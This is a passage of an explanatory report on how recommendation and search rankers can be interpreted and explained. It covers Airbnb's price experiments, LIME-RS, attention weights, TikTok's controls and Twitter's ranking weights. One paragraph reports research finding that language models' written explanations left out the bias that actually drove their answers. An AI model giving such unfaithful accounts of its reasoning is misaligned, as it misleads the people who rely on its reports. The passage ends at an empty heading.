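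Even so, Google was still using the older ranker in spring 2026. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search*, Nikola Todorovic, a director of engineering at Google Search, said that AI Overviews, the summaries above some results, were built on retrieval and ranking that was still "the old school". He said Google had kept learned models in separate parts of the system so that engineers could debug them. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, also ran on Search but had more infrastructure of its own.

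McGill University's *Experts* (2026), by contrast, describes an overhaul, due on 26 May 2026, that would make Google's search engine "entirely powered" by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both descriptions could be accurate if Gemini writes the answers and the older system still finds and ranks the pages those answers draw on. But Todorovic spoke before the overhaul, so it is uncertain how much of the older ranking remains.

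Even if Google's page scores all remain readable, they explain less of what users see than they used to. To write an AI Overview, Google may run several related searches and have a model combine the results. An engineer could read every page's score in those searches and still not know why the summary relied on one page rather than another.

Google also had a commercial reason to add this layer. Liz Reid, the head of Search, told Michigan Public (2026) that people who search in conversation reveal more about what they want, including when they have moved from researching to buying, and that this lets Google show them better adverts.

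## What Airbnb's engineers could no longer see, and what it cost to restore it

Google fed the outputs of its neural networks into a ranking sum that engineers could still read. Airbnb, where hosts rent homes to guests, let a single network order its search results. Its engineers then wrote two unusually frank papers about what they could no longer explain. They also made the effect of one input, a listing's price, interpretable again and measured how bookings changed, a kind of test that companies rarely publish.

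### From a hand-written score to a network

Airbnb's ranker orders the listings available for a guest's destination and dates by how likely the guest is to book them. Engineers wrote the first version's scoring formula by hand. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) reports that replacing this formula with gradient-boosted trees produced one of the largest single increases in bookings in the company's history. The trees kept improving for a while, but then new experiments made no difference for long periods, and the team turned to neural networks.

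The first network to go online had one hidden layer of 32 units. It used the same features and training objective as the decision trees, and it brought in no more bookings than they did. Its main value was to show that Airbnb's software could run a network on live traffic.

The next version had a different objective. Airbnb's main offline measure, NDCG, scores a ranking by how near the top it puts the listing the guest booked. First place scores 1, second 0.63, ninth 0.30 and tenth 0.29, so moving the booked listing from second to first raises the score far more than moving it from tenth to ninth. The engineers trained the network on pairs of listings, one booked and one not, and weighted each pair by how much NDCG would change if the two swapped places. Haldar and colleagues call this their first breakthrough.

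The engineers then built a hybrid that also took in the leaf each boosted tree had reached and the prediction of a factorisation machine. They found its complexity "staggering". Training on ten times as much data let them drop the extra models, leaving a network with 195 inputs and two hidden layers of 127 and 83 units. This network was simpler than the ranker it replaced, but the engineers still struggled to interpret it.

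The network also needed less upkeep than the trees, for which engineers had maintained an elaborate pipeline that tracked bookings across neighbourhoods and cities. For the network, they combined the city in the search with the map square around the listing, and the network learned an embedding for each combination. They plotted the values for San Francisco on a map and saw a preference for the main sights, and for areas further south over closer areas across the congested bridges. They could interpret this part of the network because each embedding corresponded to a place they knew.

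### Four ways of looking at the network

The engineers had relied on partial dependence plots to interpret the tree models. They tried four other methods on the neural network, but none fully replaced the plots.

The engineers first tried to split a score into a contribution from each input, as one can with logistic regression. This can't be done cleanly in a neural network whose hidden units output zero whenever the sum of their inputs is negative. Suppose a unit receives +3 from a low price and −2 from a small number of rooms, so it outputs 1. Without the price it would output 0, so the price seems to contribute +1. Without the rooms it would output 3, so the rooms seem to contribute −2. These contributions add up to −1, but the output was 1.

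The engineers next tried ablation, which means removing a feature, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it gets. The differences were no bigger than the noise between training runs, probably because other features carried much of the same information. If no single feature seems to matter, an engineer could justify removing them one by one until none were left.

Ablation was more useful on a whole group of features. In *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*, Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020) investigated why the ranker did badly on new listings, whose NDCG was 6% lower than that of established ones. They removed every feature based on guests' past behaviour, such as the number of earlier bookings, and NDCG fell by 4.5%. The network relied on data that new listings didn't have. The team then began estimating the missing figures from similar listings nearby, and bookings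 of new listings rose by 14% and bookings overall by 0.38%.

The third method, permutation, shuffles one feature's values among the test examples without retraining. The more the ranking worsens, the more important the feature should be. By this measure, the number of rooms was one of the most important features, a result the engineers considered nonsensical. The number of rooms is related to the price, the number of guests and the amenities, so shuffling it creates listings that never occur, such as a one-room flat for ten people. The test did help to find useless features, because if shuffling a feature changed nothing, the model probably wasn't using it.

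Finally, the engineers built TopBot, short for top-bottom analyser, which doesn't alter the inputs. It ranks the listings for a set of test searches and compares those at the top with those at the bottom. Top listings were cheaper, which suggested that the network was sensitive to price. The two groups had similar review figures, so the network wasn't using reviews as the team had expected. Such comparisons gave the engineers something to investigate but can't establish a cause. If small flats are cheap and the network ranks small flats highly, cheap listings will be at the top even if the network doesn't use price.

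### Taking price out of the network

Successful new rankers had tended to lower the average price of the results, yet guests still usually booked something cheaper than the median listing they saw. The engineers wondered whether the network was ranking cheap listings too low, but it had no single weight on price that they could check.

They therefore removed price from the network's inputs and gave it a term of its own:

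score = network(user, search, listing without its price) − tanh(w × P + b)

P = log((1 + price) / (1 + median price))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Training set w to 0.33 and b to −0.9, and with those two numbers an engineer can work out the price term for any listing. If the median price were $100, the term would be:

| Price | P | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
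| $50 | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| $100 | 0 | 0.72 |
| $200 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Raising the price from $100 to $200 lowers the score by 0.13 for any city, guest or listing. Airbnb's training method converts the gap between two scores into a probability using the σ function from logistic regression, so a gap of 0.13 means a guest choosing between two otherwise equal listings would pick the cheaper one about 53% of the time. The term doesn't capture everything related to price, because the network could still estimate the price from the location and number of rooms.

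In a live test against the existing network, the average price of search results fell by 5.7%, as the engineers had intended, but bookings fell by 1.5%. Haldar and colleagues suspected that price interacts heavily with other features, so a model that treats it separately fits the data less well. The drop in NDCG on the training data as well as the test data supported this explanation.

The engineers' second design let price interact with other features again, but made the model monotonic in price, meaning that raising a listing's price could never raise its score. They fed in −P instead of P and squared every weight on the way from price to the output, so that none could be negative. They used tanh in the hidden layers because it always rises with its input. A second set of units, which never received the price, did not have these restrictions. With this design, bookings fell by 1.6%.

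For the third attempt, they left the network's structure alone and added a hint during training:

loss = α × booking loss + (1 − α) × price loss

The booking loss penalises the network for scoring the booked listing below the other one in the pair, and the price loss penalises it for scoring the cheaper listing below the more expensive one. The engineers lowered α as far as they could without reducing NDCG offline. When the model ran live, prices fell by 3.3% and bookings by 0.67%. The drop in bookings hadn't shown up offline because the offline test could only reorder the top results in old logs, while the live ranker had to order every available listing.

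### One search at a time

After three failures, the engineers needed to find out what the original network did with price. Partial dependence plots had shown gently sloping straight lines, which contradicted everything else the team knew. Averaging may explain the straight lines. Suppose scores drop steeply at around $60 in a cheap town, $150 in a city and $400 in a resort. The average of the three curves falls in three small steps, and over thousands of searches the steps merge into a gentle slope.

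The team then drew a separate curve for each listing in a single search instead of averaging them, varying the listing's price while keeping everything else fixed. Statisticians call these individual conditional expectation plots. The curves sloped downwards, both in that search and in a random sample of others. The original network already ranked cheaper listings higher, and the new designs had been pushing prices down at the expense of quality.

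Drawing the plots did not reduce bookings, because it only required running the existing network on altered inputs. If the engineers had drawn them first, they would have had good reason to doubt all three experiments.

The engineers then looked again at the gap between the prices guests saw and the prices they booked. It was much wider in less popular cities, many of them in developing markets. They now suspected that the network had learned what guests in the most popular cities would pay and applied it everywhere. Search features, such as the city, also had little influence on the network. Both listings in a training pair come from the same search, so those features can't by themselves distinguish the booked listing from the other.

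The next design had two towers, like the networks Instagram uses to find candidates. One tower turns the search and the user into 100 numbers that represent an ideal listing, and the other turns an actual listing into 100 numbers. A listing ranks higher the closer its numbers are to those of the ideal listing. Bookings rose by 0.6% and revenue by 0.75%, although average prices fell by 2.3%.

| Design | Average price of results | Bookings |
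|---|---|---|
| Separate price term | −5.7% | −1.5% |
| Monotonic network | Similar to the separate term | −1.6% |
| Price hint in training | −3.3% | −0.67% |
| Two towers | −2.3% | +0.6% |

Nobody can read the 100 numbers directly. But when the engineers redrew the price curves, the scores of many high-quality listings now peaked at a certain price, while those of most average listings still fell steadily as the price rose. This was consistent with the network having learned a right price for each trip. A map of the search embeddings also showed clusters of searches with similar numbers of guests and lengths of stay. Haldar and colleagues say these results gave them enough confidence to move on, but are not hard evidence that the network worked as they intended.

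The curves also can't show whether the network's rankings match what guests prefer. A ranker that puts cheap listings at the top helps them get booked, and the next ranker is trained on those bookings. To correct for this, the engineers gave the network each listing's past position as an input during training, blanked it out 15% of the time so the network wouldn't rely on it too much, and set it to zero when ranking. Bookings rose by 0.7% and revenue by 1.8%. They concluded that successive models had overestimated how much guests preferred low prices, nearly the opposite of what they had first suspected.

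### Did readability cost the bookings?

The 1.5% loss in bookings may not be due to interpretability, because the first design changed two things at once. It separated price from the other features, which made the effect of price readable, and it let price push the score in only one direction. The monotonic network kept the one-way restriction but let price interact with everything else, so nobody could draw the effect of price as a single curve, and it lost about as many bookings. The training hint also lost bookings, though it made no part of the model readable. All three designs favoured cheap listings more than the original network did.

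This also counts against the engineers' first explanation. If separating price had caused the loss, letting it interact again should have recovered some bookings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the squared weights may have made the second network harder to train and the paper gives no margins of error.

There is still reason to expect a readable price term to reduce ranking performance. The two-tower curves peaked at certain prices for some listings and not for others, and a single curve for all listings can't do that. Engineers could understand the price term at a glance because it was the same for every search. Airbnb reported no test that isolated the effect of readability, which would have required a separate price curve that was free to rise and fall, perhaps with each price measured against others in the same city.

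Airbnb would not accept losing 1.5% of bookings, since it launched the two-tower network for a gain of 0.6%. Haldar and colleagues had already wholeheartedly recommended neural networks to other companies, even though the networks were harder to interpret. But they kept boosted trees for medium-sized problems, where they considered the trees about as accurate as neural networks and easier to handle.

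### Additive and lattice rankers at Google

Google researchers have tested a ranker that gives *every* feature its own curve. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, trained a small neural network for each feature and added up the results:

score = w₁(q) × f₁(x₁) + w₂(q) × f₂(x₂) + …

Each x is a feature of the item, and each f is a curve that an engineer can plot. A curve can both rise and fall, unlike Airbnb's price term. The weights depend on q, the context of the search, so distance can count for more when someone is looking for a hotel than for a convention centre. On a sample of records from the Chrome Web Store, these weights raised NDCG from 38.9 to 42.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. The weights can stretch or flatten a curve but can't move its peak, so if the ideal price is $60 in one city and $200 in another, an engineer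 would have to add price relative to the local median as a feature.

On a public web-search dataset, the additive ranker scored 45.1 and an ordinary neural network 47.3, a difference of nearly 5%. Airbnb had seen significant differences in bookings between models whose NDCG differed by only 0.7%, so a gap of nearly 5% could reduce bookings substantially, although the datasets are too different to estimate by how much. The training objective mattered more. The same additive model scored only 36.5 when the researchers trained it to predict each page's relevance instead of to rank pages. Comparisons that use a poorly trained additive model can therefore also exaggerate how much ranking quality is lost by making a model readable.

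A hybrid scored highest, at 48.2. It fed the outputs of the additive model's curves into an ordinary neural network, which again hid how they were combined. A company choosing by NDCG would have picked the hybrid, even though it was harder to interpret than the additive model alone.

Airbnb's engineers had taken the idea of a monotonic ranker from lattice models, which Google had tested on YouTube. A lattice is a large look-up table. The model scores an item by finding the entries nearest to its features and blending them. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) describes one that ranked videos to watch next. It used 12 features with three levels each, which made 531,441 entries, too many for anyone to read. But Google constrained the table so that raising any feature could never lower a video's score. One feature might be how often people had watched two videos in the same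 session. An auditor who knows about this guarantee can rely on it without inspecting the entries.

On past clicks, the constrained model was about 0.5% less accurate than an unconstrained one. In live experiments it did better on engagement, though the paper gives no figure. The click records covered only videos that the old system had ranked highly. The unconstrained model seems to have fitted those closely but given odd scores to the rest, which a live ranker also has to order. Airbnb's price hint had the opposite result, since it did no harm offline but did harm in live use. Both results arose because the company's records were not representative of everything its ranker had to score.

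Other tests in the same paper suggest when a constraint helps. One model had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business, and engineers constrained it so that more similar names or addresses could never lower its confidence in a match. The model had only 8,000 training examples, and dropping the constraint reduced its accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%. The constraint was correct, and it kept the model from learning chance patterns in a small dataset. "Cheaper is always better" may have been false for some of Airbnb's guests, and the company had 1.7 billion training pairs to learn the exceptions from.

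### Reading embeddings with sparse autoencoders

Airbnb's plots treat the network as a sealed box and vary its inputs. Researchers have since tried to read the numbers inside recommenders with sparse autoencoders, a method they borrowed from work on language models. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is an early example. The method assumes that an embedding blends many recognisable traits, of which any one user has only a few, and tries to separate them:

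u ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero

Here u is a user's embedding. Each d is a pattern shared by all users, and each a is how strongly this user shows it. Training minimises

error = |u − rebuilt u|² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first part keeps the rebuilt embedding close to the original. The second penalizes every active pattern, which keeps their number low, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

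*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, applied this to embeddings of 5,027 American shoppers. The autoencoder rewrote each embedding, a list of 128 numbers, as a combination of about 23 patterns from a set of 512. A language model then named each pattern by comparing the purchases of people who showed it with those of people who didn't. The researchers could search the embeddings in plain English for people who had recently had a baby or moved house. Those at the top of the results were 5.3 times as likely as the average shopper to have reported the event. An older statistical method reached 4.75 times, which means much of the information was available without an autoencoder.

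The researchers also needed a test with a known answer, so they had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 imaginary shoppers with known mixtures of 75 habits, such as owning a dog. They then trained a neural recommender on the histories, and the autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 habits from the recommender's embeddings. This is encouraging, but the researchers had given the data the structure that the method is designed to find.

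Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Kozaczuk and colleagues, give more reason for caution. They found in 2026 that autoencoders with patterns fixed at random values could match fully trained ones on language models. In the Amazon tests, the random version matched the trained one only when the embeddings were very short compared with the number of patterns. The team did not repeat that comparison on real data.

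A correct list of the patterns in an embedding doesn't show how the recommender uses them. A "new parent" pattern may be present without affecting any score. As *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, relevance in a two-tower system depends on the user's and the item's embeddings together, so reading one alone isn't enough. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) describes a partial check that replaces a layer's output with the autoencoder's version, runs the rest of the recommender and measures how much worse its predictions get. If the predictions hardly change, the patterns contain most of what the later layers need. To learn whether one pattern caused one recommendation, an engineer would still have to remove that pattern and run the model again.

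An auditor could use the method to look for sensitive information that a list of inputs doesn't reveal, such as an inferred pregnancy. If the autoencoder found a pattern that corresponded to pregnancy, engineers could remove it. If it found none, the embeddings might still contain that information. Anyone with the embeddings could also use the same search to pick out pregnant users, a risk that Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge.

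They tested no production recommender, and companies that bring sparse embeddings closer to production tend to do so to save space rather than for interpretability. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (2026), Vančura and Alves modified a production-grade recommender at Recombee, which supplies recommendation software, so that it learned sparse embeddings from the start. These took up a tenth of the space with no loss of accuracy, or a hundredth with a 2.5% loss. Items could also be grouped by their active numbers into categories that people could interpret, which a shop could display as rows on its home page. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) mentions an earlier live test that used sparse embeddings for compression in a production system with roughly 100 million items.

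## What users are told about why they see something

Airbnb's engineers could change a listing's price, rerun the ranker and see the effect on its score. Users can't do that, so most of what they know about why they see an item comes from the company.

Item-to-item recommendations were easy to explain, because the purchase that raised a product's score was also a reason the customer could understand. Later models gave companies no ready-made reason. Zhang and Chen describe two responses. Some researchers built explanations into the model, for example by linking the factors in matrix factorisation to named product features. Others generated a post-hoc explanation separately, which doesn't reduce accuracy because the ranker is unchanged.

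A post-hoc explanation can be simple and convincing but wrong. An explanation taken directly from the model contains numbers the model used, though it can be incomplete or hard to follow. For example, the five television shows in one such explanation made up only 40% of the prediction.

### Labels from the candidate source

The easiest method is to reuse the record of how an item became a candidate. For example, if a pasta recipe was retrieved because it is similar to a video the user liked, the app can show the label "because you liked a similar video". The label correctly describes how the recipe became a candidate, but it is unfaithful if the ranker put the recipe first for another reason, such as its length.

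Outsiders can at least check whether an explanation's factual claims are true. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) did this for TikTok by comparing its stated reasons for recommending videos to automated accounts with what those accounts had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. It always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", so these couldn't explain why it had chosen one popular video over another.

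Outsiders don't know how TikTok generates these reasons. The false ones probably come from the labelling, but they could also arise because the ranker used wrong information about the account, in which case the label would accurately describe the basis for the ranking.

### A simple model fitted around one score

LIME is a general method that treats the ranker as a sealed box. It runs the ranker on many other inputs, fits a linear model to the scores that come back, and reports the features with the largest weights. Inputs close to the one it is explaining count for more. Apart from a penalty for complexity, the fit minimises

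error = sum of closeness(x) × (ranker's score for x − linear model's score for x)²

The result depends on what counts as close. The invented network from the account of YouTube's ranker scores a video 0 if the channel is unfamiliar, 1 if the channel is familiar and the video is old, and 2 if the channel is familiar and the video is new. For a new video from a familiar channel, being new adds exactly 1. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear fit gives newness a weight of 0.5. If a combination's influence on the fit falls to a quarter with each change from the original video, the weight is 0.8. Both weights describe the same ranker and the same video, and both are below the 1 that newness actually adds.

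LIME-RS adapts LIME to recommenders. Changing features at random would produce absurd inputs, such as *The Matrix* labelled as a Western, so LIME-RS samples real items instead and picks popular ones more often. But a popular film may have little in common with the film whose recommendation is being explained.

In *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021) measured two ways this can go wrong. They ran LIME-RS ten times on the top film recommended to each user, with a different random sample each time. *Adherence* is whether the genres in the explanation belong to the film. *Constancy* is whether the ten runs agree. For first place, it is the share of runs in which the most frequent top genre comes first, so if science fiction comes first in seven of the ten runs, constancy is 70% for that user. The table averages this over users.

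| Recommender and dataset | Top genre not one of the film's | None of the top three genres is the film's | Constancy, first place | Constancy, fifth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, MovieLens 1M | 28% | 5% | 91% | 57% |
| Nearest neighbour, MovieLens Small | 24% | 2% | 88% | 56% |
| Nearest neighbour, Yahoo! Movies | 36% | 5% | 92% | 58% |
| Vector space, MovieLens 1M | 54% | 11% | 89% | 78% |
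| Vector space, MovieLens Small | 44% | 4% | 95% | 80% |
| Vector space, Yahoo! Movies | 10% | 0.2% | 97% | 91% |

With the vector space model on MovieLens 1M, repeated runs of LIME-RS mostly gave the same top genre, but more than half the time the film didn't belong to that genre. So an explanation can be consistent and still be wrong. One likely reason is that LIME-RS ranks all the genres by weight, including those the film lacks. If a user likes Westerns, that genre can come first in the explanation for a film that isn't a Western.

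Adherence is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a film can belong to a genre that had no effect on its score. Both recommenders were simple models that used the films' genres, and both were less accurate than a list of the most popular films. The error rates therefore can't be applied to a neural ranker, though they give no reason to expect a neural ranker to do better.

### Attention weights and written reasons

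A company could also show users relevance weights like those in Alibaba's ranker, usually called attention weights, although they are not shares of the score. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual*, built a model of this kind from product reviews. It gives each word a weight for each user, so a shopper who cares about battery life should have a high weight on "battery". But the final score comes from

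score = network(user embedding × item embedding, user's weighted words × item's weighted words)

The first input contains no words. If it determines most of the score, "battery" can have the largest weight and still hardly matter.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using text classifiers rather than recommenders. They could often substitute very different weights and get nearly the same prediction, in which case the original weights are at best one of several possible explanations.

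The same review-based project included a counterfactual method, which looks for a change to the user's features that would reverse the order of two items. Its explanations are more likely to be faithful, because they show what the ranker does when its input changes. But companies have a reason to keep such explanations private. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) warns that they are especially open to abuse, because they reveal which changes would alter a recommendation.

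A language model can write a fluent explanation for a recommendation, and Ge and colleagues propose checking the facts in it. That check would catch a false claim that a phone's battery lasts two days, but not "we chose this because you care about battery life" if the ranker had chosen the phone for its price. To give the ranker's actual reason, the language model would need results from the ranker, such as the phone's score with the battery information removed.

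Language models can be unreliable even when explaining their own answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their written explanations omitted the pattern. A language model that explains a separate ranker's choices has even less information to work from, unless engineers give it the ranker's results.

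### Which reasons persuade

Researchers were studying how explanations affect users long before neural rankers. Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl published the best-known early test, *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, in 2000. They showed 21 explanations to 78 users of the film site MovieLens and asked, for each explanation, how likely the user would be to see the film. The most persuasive was a bar chart that grouped similar users' ratings into good, neutral and bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right for that user did nearly as well. A more detailed graph, which also showed how similar the other users were, did worse than an explanation with no data.

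In a second experiment, the researchers couldn't establish that explanations helped people choose better films. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney pursued that question with books in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005). They asked people to rate a book from the explanation alone, and again after looking at the book's details. People who saw a chart of similar users' ratings, the style that had been most persuasive for films, tended to overrate the book. Explanations that used keywords from the book, or the user's own earlier ratings, led to more accurate estimates.

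Which explanations persuade users also depends on how much a mistake would harm them. ACM RecSys' *Paper Session 1* summarises a study of simulated and real dating platforms with 287 participants. Explanations that considered both people worked better than those that considered only the recipient when accepting a match carried a significant financial or emotional burden, but they worked less well when the burden was negligible. Watching one more video is a very small burden, so a feed's operator may gain little from giving fuller explanations.

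Spotify went further and let a model choose the explanations. Its home page arranges music on shelves, and each shelf has a title that serves as the reason for what is on it. McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018), in *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, trained a model to predict whether a user would stream an item under a given explanation, using facts such as the user's region, recent listening and the time of day. The system usually picks the option with the best prediction and occasionally picks at random:

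- chance of picking the best of n options = 1 − ε + ε/n
- chance of picking each other option = ε/n

With five options and ε set to 0.1, the system chooses the best option 92% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. The random choices give another chance to options that did poorly early on by chance. If two items each have a true click rate of 10% and the system shows each ten times, they will get the same number of clicks only 31.3% of the time. Without random choices, the system might never again show the item that got fewer clicks.

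In a live test, the method significantly increased engagement. McInerney and colleagues list as an open question whether the reward they maximise approximates user satisfaction. Spotify's patent, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, gives click-through rate as an example of satisfaction.

This reward does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful. If an album gets more streams under "Popular near you" than under "Because you listen to jazz", the system will learn to use "Popular near you", even if the user's jazz listening made the album a good prediction. Both titles may be true of the album, but the actual reason for the choice is that the model predicted this album would get played under this title.

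Explanations for users survived when readable rankers mostly did not, because an explanation, such as a title on a shelf, needn't restrict the ranker. Airbnb's readable price term did restrict what its ranker could learn, and bookings fell. A company can also A/B test several titles and keep the one that earns most. The launch rule that worked against interpretable models therefore favours explanations, but it leads companies to choose them for their effect on users.

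### Reasons that let users find a mistake

Researchers do recognise other aims for explanations. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, cited by Anelli and colleagues, list seven: trust, satisfaction, persuasiveness, efficiency, effectiveness, transparency and scrutability, which means that users can tell the system it is wrong.

Users can correct a recommendation if the reason they are given refers to something specific enough to recognise as wrong, and if they can change it. Amazon's early system met both conditions, because a customer could see that a recommendation was based on a tent and remove the tent. "This video is popular in your country" gives a user nothing to correct. When TikTok cites a comment that a user never made, the user can see that the reason is false but has no comment to delete.

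The reason also has to be faithful to how the score was computed. If the tent had not affected the score, removing it would have changed nothing, and the customer might have concluded that the control was broken.

### Notices and interest editors

When TikTok launched its notices, Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* called them a good but limited step and compared their narrow language and scope to the explanations shown with online adverts. Newer tools let users edit the interests a company has inferred about them.

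Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a feature called Your Algorithm. It launched in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, Instagram's short videos. Instagram extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, by which time it was available worldwide in English. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one, and the change applies in all three places. A recommended post may also have a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change that preference.

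This is much more scrutable than TikTok's notices, because someone who has given up running can correct the label immediately. But the label "running" doesn't show which of the user's actions led Instagram to infer the interest, or why this running post ranked above the others. The summary could also omit an interest that strongly affects the ranker, or one that is hard to put into words. Instagram's announcement gives no figure for how much a feed changes after an edit.

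Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists other controls for its apps. Users can mark a recommendation "Not interested", hide posts that contain chosen words, snooze suggested posts for 30 days, or switch to a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. The chronological feed is the easiest of these to check because users can see the order themselves.

Social Media Today predicted that few people would adjust Your Algorithm, so offering it would carry little risk for Meta. If so, these tools could survive because too few people use them to affect revenue much, whereas Spotify's titles survive for a different reason.

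### Do the controls change the feed?

*PILOT* (2025) notes that users can't easily tell whether their feedback signals work. When a user presses "Not interested", for example, the feed may change, but it changes all the time anyway, and the user has no second account with the same history to compare it with.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to give new TikTok accounts the same viewing history as an existing one. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok's servers about one account's viewing, altered them to look as if they came from new accounts, and sent them again. When they checked the method, the copies received about as many cooking videos as the original.

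The experiment used copies of accounts that had watched cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested", about the same as for accounts with no history. The copies that used the button had watched each cooking video before marking it, so the button's effect outweighed that of watching.

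The researchers then ran five rounds for each of three topics. In a final phase, some accounts that had been rejecting a topic started watching it again. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account then received significantly more of the topic than an account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | "Not interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
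| Cooking | 3 of 5 rounds | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The effect of TikTok's "Not Interested" button can be short-lived, as Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reported. However, the topic reappeared on accounts that had gone back to watching it, which TikTok could reasonably treat as a change of mind. For someone trying to stay away from betting videos, watching them again can therefore undo an explicit request.

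The button therefore works, at least for an automated account that uses it on every video about one topic. TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press, where many people may never find it. Real users are also less persistent and have many interests. Some have told other researchers that the button doesn't stop unwanted videos, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that a statistically significant drop can still fall short of what people expect.

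The percentages may not hold for long either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the app were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date.

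## What outsiders can check: Twitter's code in 2023 and X's in 2026

Kaplan and colleagues measured what TikTok's "Not interested" button does without seeing any of the app's code. Outsiders should be able to learn more from published code. Twitter, now X, is the best case for finding out how much more, because it has released large parts of its ranking code for two different systems, one in 2023 and one in 2026.

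### The 2023 ranker was already a neural network

Twitter put its code online on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The announcement, quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (mjtsai, 2023), describes the usual candidate generation and ranking, followed by filters and other hand-written rules. Twitter described the ranking model as a neural network with about 48 million parameters, the values set during training.

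The network relied heavily on hand-made features. Twitter said there were thousands, while the newsletter helloai said there were hundreds. Some came from separate models, such as one that estimated how likely one user was to interact with another. Twitter's engineers could change a named feature and rerun the ranker, as engineers could with a DLRM. Outsiders couldn't do the same, because Twitter released the code for training the model but not the trained model. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that key parameters and feature sets were also missing.

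A feature's name can also mislead people who can't test what it does. Readers quickly found terms such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican" in the code, and some concluded that Twitter ranked those authors differently. Twitter's engineers replied that the terms only collected statistics, and removed them. Nobody outside the company could run the system to check either claim.

The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. In his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. If a subscriber's tweet scores 1, even a fourfold boost won't lift it above a tweet that scores 5, but a much smaller boost will lift it above one that scores 1.1. The effect on reach therefore depends on the competing tweets, and only Twitter could measure it.

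### How many likes is a reply worth?

The most useful thing Twitter published was the set of weights in its value formula, which it released separately because they weren't in the code. Press accounts of these weights contradict each other on whether a reply counted for far more than a like or far less.

| Where the weights come from | Like | Retweet | Reply | Reply ÷ like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
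| Widely shared list, 2023 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Heavy ranker, first version, 2023 | 0.5 | 1 | 27 | 54 |
| Heavy ranker, updated version, 2023 | 0.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 27 |
| X's ranker, August 2026 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

21CTO's *Inside Twitter’s Open‑Source Recommendation Algorithm* traces the retweet and reply figures in the first row to a file in a search component that helped to find candidates. So the list in that row, which mjtsai's post repeated as "the ranking parameters", doesn't describe the heavy ranker. pashanomics's *Twitter Algorithm Review* also found that the value of a like differed between the light and heavy rankers. A tweet with many replies and few likes might do badly in an early stage and well in a later one, if it got that far.

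The two rows for the heavy ranker are versions of the same file. CSMaP relayed an early reading of it by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets and a reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75. Narayanan noted that Twitter updated the file soon after the release. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new reply weight as 13.5, which is 27 times the weight of a like. The figure of 27 is right for both versions, but it counts retweets in the first and likes in the second. Press reports were still using the retweet figure in 2026.

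The mix-up matters because it contributes to a mistaken history of the system. In fact, X replaced one neural ranker with another. In 2023 the heavy ranker already multiplied the weights by probabilities that a neural network had predicted for each user. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, nonetheless described the 2023 version to the press as "hard coded". On this account, Twitter computed a score from counts of a post's likes, shares and replies, whereas X now predicts what the user will do. That may be fair to the search component, whose parameters refer to counts, but it is wrong about the heavy ranker.

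### What X removed in January 2026

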